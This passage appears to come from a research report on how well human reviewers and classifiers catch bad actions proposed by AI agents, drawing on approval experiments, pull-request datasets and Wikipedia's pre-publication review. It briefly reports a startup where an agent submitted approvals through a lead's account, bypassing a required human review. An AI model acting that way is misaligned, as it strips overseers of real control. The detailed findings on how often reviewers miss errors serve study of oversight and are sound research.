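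Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that replaces the user in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through only 6 that they had refused. The remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
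| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic classifier missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

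Human reviewers add more in other kinds of review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on bugs from real pull requests, and the best one missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. The benchmark can't measure how often people catch bugs, though, because its design fixes the human score at 50%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

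Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every harmful command, so the classifier's 89% catch rate is only useful if the classifier also let most harmless commands through.

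### From prompts to proposals

The testers had little stake in the code, so they had less reason to be careful than a personnel manager who will have to answer complaints from Leeds. Anthropic has some evidence about people who do have a stake, from real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. So people working on their own projects also approve harmful actions. But the two groups of users may have been doing different work, and these percentages don't measure how often users caught a harmful action.

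A permission prompt also differs from a finished proposal. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its prompts, so they may read larger units of work more closely. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more errors. If one plan in ten contained a real mistake and users caught every one, those plans would account for only 10 of the 39 percentage points, and users would also be rejecting about a third of the sound plans.

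Users who reject a sound plan may have changed their minds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent, and several changed their request after seeing what it had produced.

A proposal may get more attention than a prompt, but its mistakes can be harder to see. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who knows what it does, while an edit that changes "five" to "ten" looks fine, and the manager can only find the mistake by opening the memo. The 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how many bad handbook edits a manager would catch, and it could be too high or too low.

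### Judging an agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a task closer to reviewing a proposal. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to imagine that they had given the agent a question, gone away and come back to a finished answer. The participants then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers used real answers that they knew to be right or wrong, rather than planting errors.

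Each participant saw three kinds of summary of the agent's work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they caught 39% of the wrong answers. With a short text linked to evidence, they caught 52%, and with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, 65%. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants rarely turned down correct answers, rejecting or doubting 8% with the flowchart, 17% with the linked text and none with the checklist.

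The researchers then built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the agent's usual one, using 12 new participants and answers from a newer model. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the gain came entirely from correct answers. They wrongly rejected two of these with the old display and none with the new one. When they missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

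These participants could use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, but they still missed almost half of the wrong answers. In the earlier session with the live agent, participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate, and only three of the six people noticed.

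Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in code from an AI agent. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the task's tests in another two. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke a requirement in the written brief. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it, question the agent and make changes before submitting it.

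In one task, the code had to work out what a club member owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The planted defect made it ignore refunds. If a member paid £50 and got £50 back, the balance should be zero, but the code would report £50. Running the task's example would not necessarily reveal this, so a participant had to read the code closely or think to test a refund.

Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants fixed 28, or 39%. They noticed four more but failed to fix them. A reviewer who can reject a proposal only has to notice the defect, which would put the catch rate at 45%. Both figures depend heavily on the choice of defects, since the share fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the refund task. The sample is also small. Even if all 71 results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 39% would run from about 29% to 51%.

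Few of the misses were rubber-stamping. Participants relied on the required tests alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, the participant had that evidence on the screen but didn't recognise what it meant.

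Most of these people would look like diligent reviewers in a log of their clicks. Asking them how confident they were wouldn't have done much to reveal the failures either, because after 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Results improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their earlier solutions had done, and one said afterwards that this had made them suspect a trap. Most reviewers at work don't find out so quickly what they missed. The extra caution may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

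Skill also mattered. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Reviewing code from people

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. None of them found all seven known flaws, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers who catch more bad changes may also reject more good ones.

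In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues compared a well-known kind of flaw with an obscure one. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review new code for managing employees' holidays. Eighty of the reviewers got code that was open to SQL injection, a textbook attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, and 52 of them (65%) found the flaw.

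The other 66 reviewers received code that let employees buy extra days off but never checked that the number of days was positive. An employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Only 14 reviewers (21%) noticed, although the paper's text gives 18%. Spotting this flaw requires no specialist security knowledge, but reviewers have to imagine somebody entering a negative number. All 146 reviewers also had an ordinary planted bug to find, and 76 (52%) found it.

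The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and let them look again. Sixty people still didn't find it, so inattention during the first review can't be the whole reason they missed it.

Reviewers' instructions also affect what they find. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people a 160-line change with two planted security flaws. The first wrote users' passwords to a log file when an error occurred. The second protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers with no special instructions, 1 found the first flaw (3%) and 7 found the second (21%). Of the 117 asked to look for security problems, some of them with a checklist, 46% found the first and 62% found the second.

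A catch rate therefore depends on the reviewer, the kind of error and the instructions. A personnel manager who reads proposals for clear wording may be good at finding clumsy sentences but still miss almost every wrong number.

Some experiments report only how often reviewers decide correctly, which combines bad changes they rejected with good ones they accepted. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students accept or reject six bug fixes for a program that draws charts. The students were right 70% of the time on fixes labeled high-priority and 63% on those labeled low-priority, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guessing would give 50%. The students spent about 43 seconds longer on average on the high-priority fixes.

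### What an "AI-written" label changes

Reviewers might compensate for the risk of errors by reading an agent's work more carefully than a colleague's. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with an eye tracker in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations each review four Python files as pull requests. Comments in the code attributed some sections to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI, though people had written all the code. Each section carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so any difference in how reviewers read it came from the label.

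Reviewers looked at AI-labelled sections for longer, at least when the code was complex. On one 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On very short sections it made no meaningful difference. To judge how thoroughly people read, the researchers measured how far the eye jumps between resting points, since people who read line by line make shorter jumps than people who skim. The label did not change this distance, although many reviewers said they had read the AI-labelled code more thoroughly.

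In interviews, 20 of the 32 reviewers said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 adjusted their criteria to the mistakes they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more concentrated on style and readability, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Each label also showed the request that had supposedly produced the code, and some reviewers checked whether the code matched it. The equivalent for the handbook would be comparing the edit with the memo.

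Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the reviews realistic, but they did not count how many the reviewers found, so their experiment can't show whether the extra seconds helped. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the silent defect, but they spent some of that time fixing it.

### Comparing the catch rates

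None of these experiments planted errors among an agent's proposals to a working wiki or ledger, and nobody seems to have published one that did. Even for code, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' judgement as future work. In an older, similar test, researchers planted false statements in Wikipedia articles, but those edits took effect without approval.

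Laboratory figures may be too low for some workplaces. Participants were reviewing unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and one participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said they would have checked more if it had mattered. But the figures may also be too high. Errors were common in these experiments, and both teams led by Braz excluded people who had left no sign of doing the review, so their results describe only reviewers who at least looked at the code.

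At work, reviewers approve some proposals without reading them, so the overall catch rate is the share of bad proposals they read multiplied by the share of those they catch. Suppose the handbook agent submits 100 edits, 5 of them bad. A manager who reads every edit and catches 39% of the bad ones would stop about two. If the manager reads only half of the edits, chosen without regard to risk, that falls to about one. Either way, the manager would approve most of the bad edits.

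The table covers the tests that measured how often reviewers caught specific errors. They differ too much in their tasks and reviewers to show which group was best.

| Task | Reviewers | Type of error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's commands during a session (Anthropic) | 1,053 paid testers | Clearly dangerous command | 13.6% overall; about 17% early in a session, about 5% after 50 prompts |
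| Judging an agent's finished answers, with three kinds of summary (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 technology employees | Agent's own mistakes | 39%, 52% and 65% |
| Judging an agent's finished answers, with an old and a new display (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 other technology employees | Agent's own mistakes | 54% with each |
| Checking an agent's code before handing it over (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 36 people with at least basic Python | Planted defect that passes the tests | 39% fixed; 45% noticed |
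| Reviewing a code change (Braz and colleagues, 2021) | 146 people, mostly developers | SQL injection; missing check for negative numbers; ordinary bug | 65%; 21%; 52% |
| Reviewing a code change without special instructions (Braz and colleagues, 2022) | 33 people, mostly developers | Passwords in a log file; outdated password protection | 3%; 21% |
| Reviewing the same change for security problems (Braz and colleagues, 2022) | 117 people, mostly developers | Passwords in a log file; outdated password protection | 46%; 62% |

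## How do people review pull requests from agents?

GitHub records who commented on each pull request, how long it waited and whether anyone merged it. Most studies of agents' pull requests take these records from AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. Ordinary project records like these can't show what share of bad changes reviewers catch, because nobody has a full list of the bad changes.

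The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from agents, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Many researchers use a smaller set of 33,596, which includes the comments, review decisions and changed code. These pull requests come from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of them, and Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code opened the rest. AIDev also has a sample of 6,618 pull requests from people for comparison.

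AIDev covers only public repositories, so it may not reflect how a company's staff review changes to an internal handbook. Its agents date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable. AIDev also identifies agents by account names, labels and commit details, so it sometimes counts an agent's work as a person's. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests, about one in six, from the human sample because automated agents had created them. The biggest gap is that AIDev doesn't directly measure whether merged changes were any good.

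### How many get a review?

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Of those with a recorded review, 59% had comments only from AI tools. People took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

In repositories where AIDev has pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review (71%, compared with 65%). The table's row for other repositories was calculated by subtraction.

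| Pull requests | Number | Any recorded review | A person took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 39% | 16% |
| From agents, shared repositories | 9,616 | 71% | 30% |
| From agents, other repositories | 23,980 | 26% | 10% |
| From people, shared repositories | 5,574 | 65% | 31% |

Both results can be true because 71% of the agents' pull requests came from the other repositories, where reviews were rare. The overall figure is therefore low mostly because of where the agents were working, and it isn't evidence that reviewers neglect agents' pull requests in favor of colleagues' in the same queue.

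Duma and colleagues don't explain why the other repositories had so few reviews. Some may have a single maintainer, with nobody else to ask for a review. People may also contribute to these repositories, because a repository counts as "shared" only if AIDev's small human sample includes a pull request from it.

The 61% is probably an overestimate of the share of pull requests that nobody looked at. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read and silently approved it. They may also have missed some formal approvals, because they counted 39,122 comments, exactly the size of one AIDev table described in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), and formal reviews are in a separate table with 28,875 entries.

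Some human comments on agents' pull requests aren't reviews. About 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check. Another 65% fell into a category that includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

### Review became more common, but often by one person

Projects seem to have become more careful since AIDev's data ended. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the pull requests of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests from people. Human review became less common at the company that He and colleagues studied, so the improvement in open-source projects may not extend to workplaces.

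Maintainers also seem to choose which changes to check. Among projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, between 8% and 14% went unreviewed, whatever the type of change.

Whether these reviews are independent depends on how you count the developer who gave the agent its task. In an average project, that developer was the only person to examine 40% of the agents' merged pull requests. If you count the agent as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and about 66% of agents' pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If you count the agent as a tool, the developer was checking their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25%.

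The stricter count is safer for the handbook, and it matches GitHub's rule that the person who gave the agent its task can't supply a required approval. Even an approval from a second person's account may not have come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where 27% of merges during two weeks in October 2026 rested only on approvals that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

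### Approval rises with experience

Counting reviews doesn't show how carefully people read. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that the same reviewers became less careful over time. It covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by the 400 people in AIDev who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. It sorts the reviews into deciles by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

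| Measure | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last deciles |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last deciles |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last deciles |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |

The approval rate here is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. On GitHub, a reviewer can approve, request changes or only comment, and more than half of the reviews in both deciles were only comments. A pull request can also receive several reviews before somebody merges it. So an approval rate of 42.4% doesn't mean reviewers rejected the other 57.6%, and it can't be compared with the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve.

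The rise of 14.5 percentage points may also overstate how much a typical reviewer changed. Yu and colleagues don't make clear whether they formed the deciles from each person's own history or from the raw number of reviews. If they used the raw number, the last decile would consist mostly of reviews by the 52 people who each did 50 or more, and those people may have been more lenient from the start. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem and shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

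The median size of agents' pull requests didn't fall, so approvals probably didn't rise because later pull requests were smaller and easier to approve. To test whether reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of people's pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time for agents and 37.8% for people. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents was about 10 points higher.

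This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation. But the comparison uses monthly averages and doesn't follow individual reviewers, and the July figures include only 207 reviews of people's work. If the agents had improved, we would also expect a rise limited to them.

Results for individual agents are less clear. Approval of Copilot's pull requests rose by 9.1 points from the first half of each person's reviews to the second. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. When Yu and colleagues looked only at people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about 9 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. They think this suggests that the reviewers had changed rather than the code, but acknowledge that the sample is too small to confirm this.

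The longer waiting time doesn't rule out rushed reviews, because it is measured from when the pull request opens to when the reviewer submits a review. Most of those 13.5 hours could be time in a queue. A second review of the same pull request would also look slow, because its waiting time includes the wait for the first. The data don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

### Trust, workload or habit?

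Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have justifiably come to trust agents more after seeing enough good work from them. A growing backlog may have slowed reviewers down and eventually led them to approve more. Or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking closely.

Yu and colleagues think habit, combined with a growing workload, best explains why approval rates rose. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer who had merely come to trust agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

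That argument relies on comments as a measure of inspection. Reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line. Some drop in inspection would also be reasonable if the agents' earlier changes had been reliably correct. The personnel manager might sensibly spend less time on the handbook agent's formatting changes after 200 correct ones, though not on its changes to leave limits.

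Better code and worse reviewing can produce the same records, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20% of agents' pull requests are bad, and reviewers request changes to 56% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. They would then request changes to 11.2% of all pull requests, the same as in the first decile. That rate would fall to 5.6%, as in the last decile, if the share of bad pull requests fell to 10% and reviewers stayed just as careful. It would also fall to 5.6% if the share stayed at 20% but reviewers caught only 28% of the bad ones. For every 100 pull requests, reviewers would miss 4.4 bad ones in the first case and 14.4 in the second.

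Yu and colleagues did not measure how the quality of agents' code changed, and developers updated all four agents in their main comparison during 2025. They tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that approval tracked experience more closely. But the two are hard to separate because time passes as each person reviews more.

Habit remains plausible, partly because Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted dangerous commands later in their sessions.

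### Longer waits

Waits also grew in the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, which would fit a growing workload. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026, while the median for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. But by then more of the agents' pull requests were getting a human review, which takes time even when there is no queue.

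At the startup that Manji describes, merges rose from about 45 to 129 a week after the team adopted its approval rule, and the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to almost 22. Manji treats these figures only as context, because the team's merging and testing routines changed at the same time.

If the handbook agent's proposals piled up, the manager would be under pressure to clear the queue by approving everything.

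### What gets merged and what gets rejected

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev's more popular repositories, those with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 6,774 of them (61%).

The researchers read 353 of the rejected pull requests to find out why they were rejected. In 36%, the agent had clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31% were closed for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate or a newer version of the same change. The remaining 33% had no visible reason. Maintainers rejected 39% of all closed agent pull requests, so if the sample is typical, they rejected about 14% of the total for a clear failure.

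Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 79% of them, nobody had visibly asked for a revision or added a correction. Reviewers had asked for revisions or made their own changes in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only 1 of Codex's 167. Developers may have checked Codex's work before opening the pull requests, but those checks wouldn't appear in these records.

Comparisons of merge rates have the same problem as comparisons of review rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studies code that sets up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests from undisclosed ("silent") agents and 78.9% of those from people. But within the same repositories, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's. The agents' overall rate was higher because they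 were more active in projects that merge almost everything.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on whether a pull request was merged, for both agents and people. A high merge rate may therefore reflect trust in the developer behind the agent more than the quality of the agent's code.

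*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that pull requests meant to make software run faster had a median time to merge of 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, when they came from agents, compared with 2.65 hours when they came from people. Two minutes is too short for a careful review of most performance changes, unless the developer had already read the code elsewhere.

Other projects skip review and merge agents' pull requests automatically. Projects in AIDev tend to auto-merge either all of their agent pull requests or none, and more mature projects mostly auto-merge none. Auto-merged changes tend to be smaller and more focused, and maintainers are more cautious about changes that delete existing code. But maintainers auto-merge agents' pull requests more often than people's. Apart from any automated tests, an auto-merged pull request protects readers no more than a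 direct write, although it leaves a convenient record of what changed.

### Bugs after the merge

A merge shows that a person or program accepted a change, but not that the change was sound. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked how often a merged pull request needed a repair within 30 days. They searched for later bug fixes that touched the same files, then used human annotators and an AI judge to decide whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Fixes followed 3.7% of merged pull requests from agents and 2.3% of those from people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

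These rates are low for both groups, but they leave out bugs that took longer than a month to fix and bugs that nobody found. The gap might partly reflect how readily agents fix bugs. The same agent wrote 70% of the fixes to agents' merges, and an agent already working on a project can produce in minutes a small fix that a busy developer would postpone.

It is hard to tell from this data whether review prevented bugs. Across all repositories, agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer comments and other review items. Within a single repository, the pattern reversed, and a pull request with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably get more discussion and contain more bugs.

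*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines were about as likely as people's to be changed or removed overall, but more likely to be changed by a bug fix. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Reverts, which undo a change completely, were too rare to compare reliably. The estimated revert rate for agents was 1.42 times the rate for people, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 3.54.

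The result for bug fixes depends on software correctly classifying why a developer made each change. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on 215 repositories from AIDev and found that the result changed with the classification method. It also compared 88 ways of measuring how long code lasts before somebody modifies it. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than people's code. For Devin, which works more independently, there was no reliable difference. The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is better evidence on bugs because people checked a sample of the fixes directly.

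Xia and Miller also tested whether projects that skip review have more trouble with agents' code later. They measured how often developers later changed or removed agents' lines, relative to people's lines. This relative rate was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point difference in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. The result gives some support for reviewing agents' work, but the measure counts every later change, not only repairs. Projects that skip review may also be less careful in other ways, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined together explained only 6% of the differences between projects.

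## Do wikis do better checking before or after publication?

Xia and Miller could only compare software projects that had chosen to review agents' changes with projects that had chosen not to. Wikipedia allows a better comparison, because some language editions switched from checking all edits after publication to checking newcomers' edits beforehand, each on a known date. After the switch, readers saw far fewer bad edits. There is much less evidence that the switch stopped believable errors, and in editions with few reviewers, good edits can wait weeks for approval.

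### Two ways to check an edit

On most language editions of Wikipedia, almost anyone can change almost any article immediately. A filter tests each edit against set rules as the editor saves it, and can block it. ClueBot NG, a bot (an automated account) introduced on English Wikipedia in 2010, uses a neural network to detect likely vandalism and undoes it. Volunteers called patrollers check the feed of recent changes, and other editors watch the articles that interest them. Anyone who finds a bad edit can revert it. Apart from the filter, all these checks happen after publication, so the system is mostly write-then-revert.

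German Wikipedia introduced the other system, Flagged Revisions, in 2008. Edits by trusted users still appear at once, but edits by newcomers and people without accounts wait in a queue. A reviewer can approve a waiting edit, revert it, or correct it and publish the result. On German Wikipedia, an account becomes trusted after 300 edits, at least 30 of which must have an explanatory comment.

Under Flagged Revisions, pending edits to an article build on each other, unlike pull requests, which each have their own branch. One doubtful edit can therefore hold up several good ones. If a newcomer changes a sentence and somebody else then corrects a date, readers see neither change until a reviewer has dealt with the first.

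### What happened in 17 language editions

Tran and colleagues studied 17 editions that adopted the system, from German and Russian to Albanian and Esperanto. They counted edits to articles each month for a year before and a year after the switch. They treated an edit as bad if somebody eventually reverted it, and as visible if readers could see it before that happened. For each measure *Y*, they fitted the model

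*Y* = *β*₀ + (a separate trend for each edition) + *β*₁ · *on* + *β*₂ · (*on* × *time*) + error,

where *on* is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. The coefficient *β*₁ captures a sudden jump at the switch, and *β*₂ a change in the trend afterwards. Some editions receive thousands of edits a year and others millions, so the researchers measured every change in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures. The table gives *β*₁ for each group of editors. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

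| Editors | Bad edits that readers could see | All bad edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| New accounts making their first edit | −1.76 | (0.02) | (0.00) |
| Returning account holders | (−0.35) | (−0.20) | (−0.29) |
| Everyone | −1.27 | (−0.40) | (−0.32) |

The first column shows a large effect on what readers saw, almost entirely among the people whose edits now had to wait. But the system didn't noticeably improve what people submitted. The share of edits reverted stayed about the same in every group, so there is little sign that newcomers took more care because they expected a review.

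The main downside was a drop in edits from people without accounts. This drop seems to be significant after correction for multiple tests, since the reported p-value of 0.003 is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625, although according to the paper's text it is not. Newcomers were also less likely to return for a second editing session, but the effect was very small. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller losses in the other groups.

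Hungarian Wikipedia later tried the reverse in 2018 and 2019, when it stopped hiding unreviewed edits. *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023) reports that the share of damaging edits rose by only two or three percentage points. The number of damaging edits rose more than their share did, because people without accounts edited more overall. Together with the drop in the 17 editions, this suggests that a queue discourages both vandals and well-meaning visitors. An agent would keep submitting proposals however long they waited, so this drawback matters less for a handbook that only an agent maintains.

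The first column is an imperfect measure of how well reviewers work, for two reasons. A reader who commented on Bayer's article pointed out that editions configure the system differently, and that Finnish Wikipedia, one of the 17, checks edits after publication. The bigger problem is that a false but believable statement counts as a good edit if a reviewer approves it and nobody ever reverts it. Unreverted errors also counted as good edits before the switch. The results therefore show that reviewers stopped many edits that somebody would have reverted anyway, but not how often they caught errors that are hard to recognise.

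### Why communities scaled it back

Despite these results, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, stopped adding the system to new editions in 2017. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) examines why support faded. It draws on an analysis of 67 documents, mostly discussions among editors, and interviews with seven people who knew the system.

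Backlogs were one of the main complaints. The table shows how long pages had been waiting for review in six of the editions that publish figures.

| Edition | Median wait | 5% had waited longer than |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Albanian | 2 days | 173 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

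The number of reviewers explains part of the difference. When Tran and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights and Russian Wikipedia had 2,422.

A rough calculation shows how much the wait matters. Let *b* be the share of edits that are bad and *c* the catch rate, as before. Let *t* be the number of hours that a caught error stays visible under write-then-revert, and *D* the number of hours that a good edit waits in a queue. Suppose the same people would catch the same errors under both systems. The errors they miss then do equal harm either way and drop out of the comparison. For each edit, the queue saves readers an average of *bct* hours of exposure to an error but costs them (1 − *b*)*D* hours of an outdated page. If an hour of the error does *w* times as much harm as an hour of the outdated page, the queue is worth having when

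*w* · *bct* > (1 − *b*)*D*.

Suppose a quarter of newcomers' edits are bad, and patrollers would catch 80% of those within an hour of publication. With a two-hour wait, as on German Wikipedia, reviewing edits first is worthwhile if an error is more than 7.5 times as harmful as an outdated page. A libel about a living person could easily be that harmful. With a 13-day wait, the error would have to be about 1,170 times as harmful.

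The company handbook is an easier case because the manager would otherwise check it only on Fridays. If 5% of the agent's edits are bad, the manager catches 40% of those, an error caught after publication would stay up for 72 hours, and proposals wait three hours, then *w* only has to be about 2. All of these inputs except the waits are invented, and a queue that requires someone to look at every edit might also raise the catch rate.

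Some smaller editions dealt with their backlogs by asking for a setting that shows readers the newest version even if nobody has reviewed it. This keeps pages current, but readers see vandalism again, so the review queue loses most of its purpose.

Reviewers also disagreed about what they were approving. One German editor could find only an instruction to check for obvious, deliberate vandalism. A Polish moderator told Tran and colleagues that some reviewers used the system to demand higher quality. An English editor asked whether a reviewer had to find out if a cited offline book was real. Under the narrow standard, a reviewer who approves a false sentence that doesn't look like vandalism has done the job properly, because approval doesn't mean the sentence is true. Readers may still assume that a page that passed review was checked for accuracy. The handbook has the same problem unless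 the company tells the manager whether approval means "no obvious damage" or "I compared this with the memo".

Editors also objected on principle, because Wikipedia had let almost everyone edit on equal terms and the system divided them into those who could approve edits and those who had to wait. German editors still voted 905 to 362 to keep it after a one-year trial. English Wikipedia's editors decided they could never review edits to every article. After years of polls and trials, they settled on Pending Changes, a limited version for pages with a history of vandalism. A Foundation employee looked for the figures behind the decision to stop new deployments and found only a general feeling that the system was bad.

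The 2024 study relies heavily on translated documents and on interviews with people willing to speak English, so small editions may have had other reasons that these sources don't show.

### What checking afterwards misses

Publishing edits first and reverting bad ones later works well against obvious vandalism, partly because bots help revert it quickly. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that bad edits took almost twice as long to revert when the bot ClueBot NG was down. People and other programs eventually undid the edits that the bot would normally have caught.

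False statements that look like ordinary facts last longer. In late 2007 the philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted 36 invented claims into Wikipedia articles about philosophers. According to his published log, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, editors had removed 15 of them (42%) after 48 hours and marked another 3 as needing a source. The other 18 were still there, unmarked.

Some of the false claims that survived were dull, such as one that friends of Immanuel Kant passed round manuscripts of his poetry. Editors took less than eight hours to remove a story about Hegel running naked through a foyer. But they didn't catch the absurd claim that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose.

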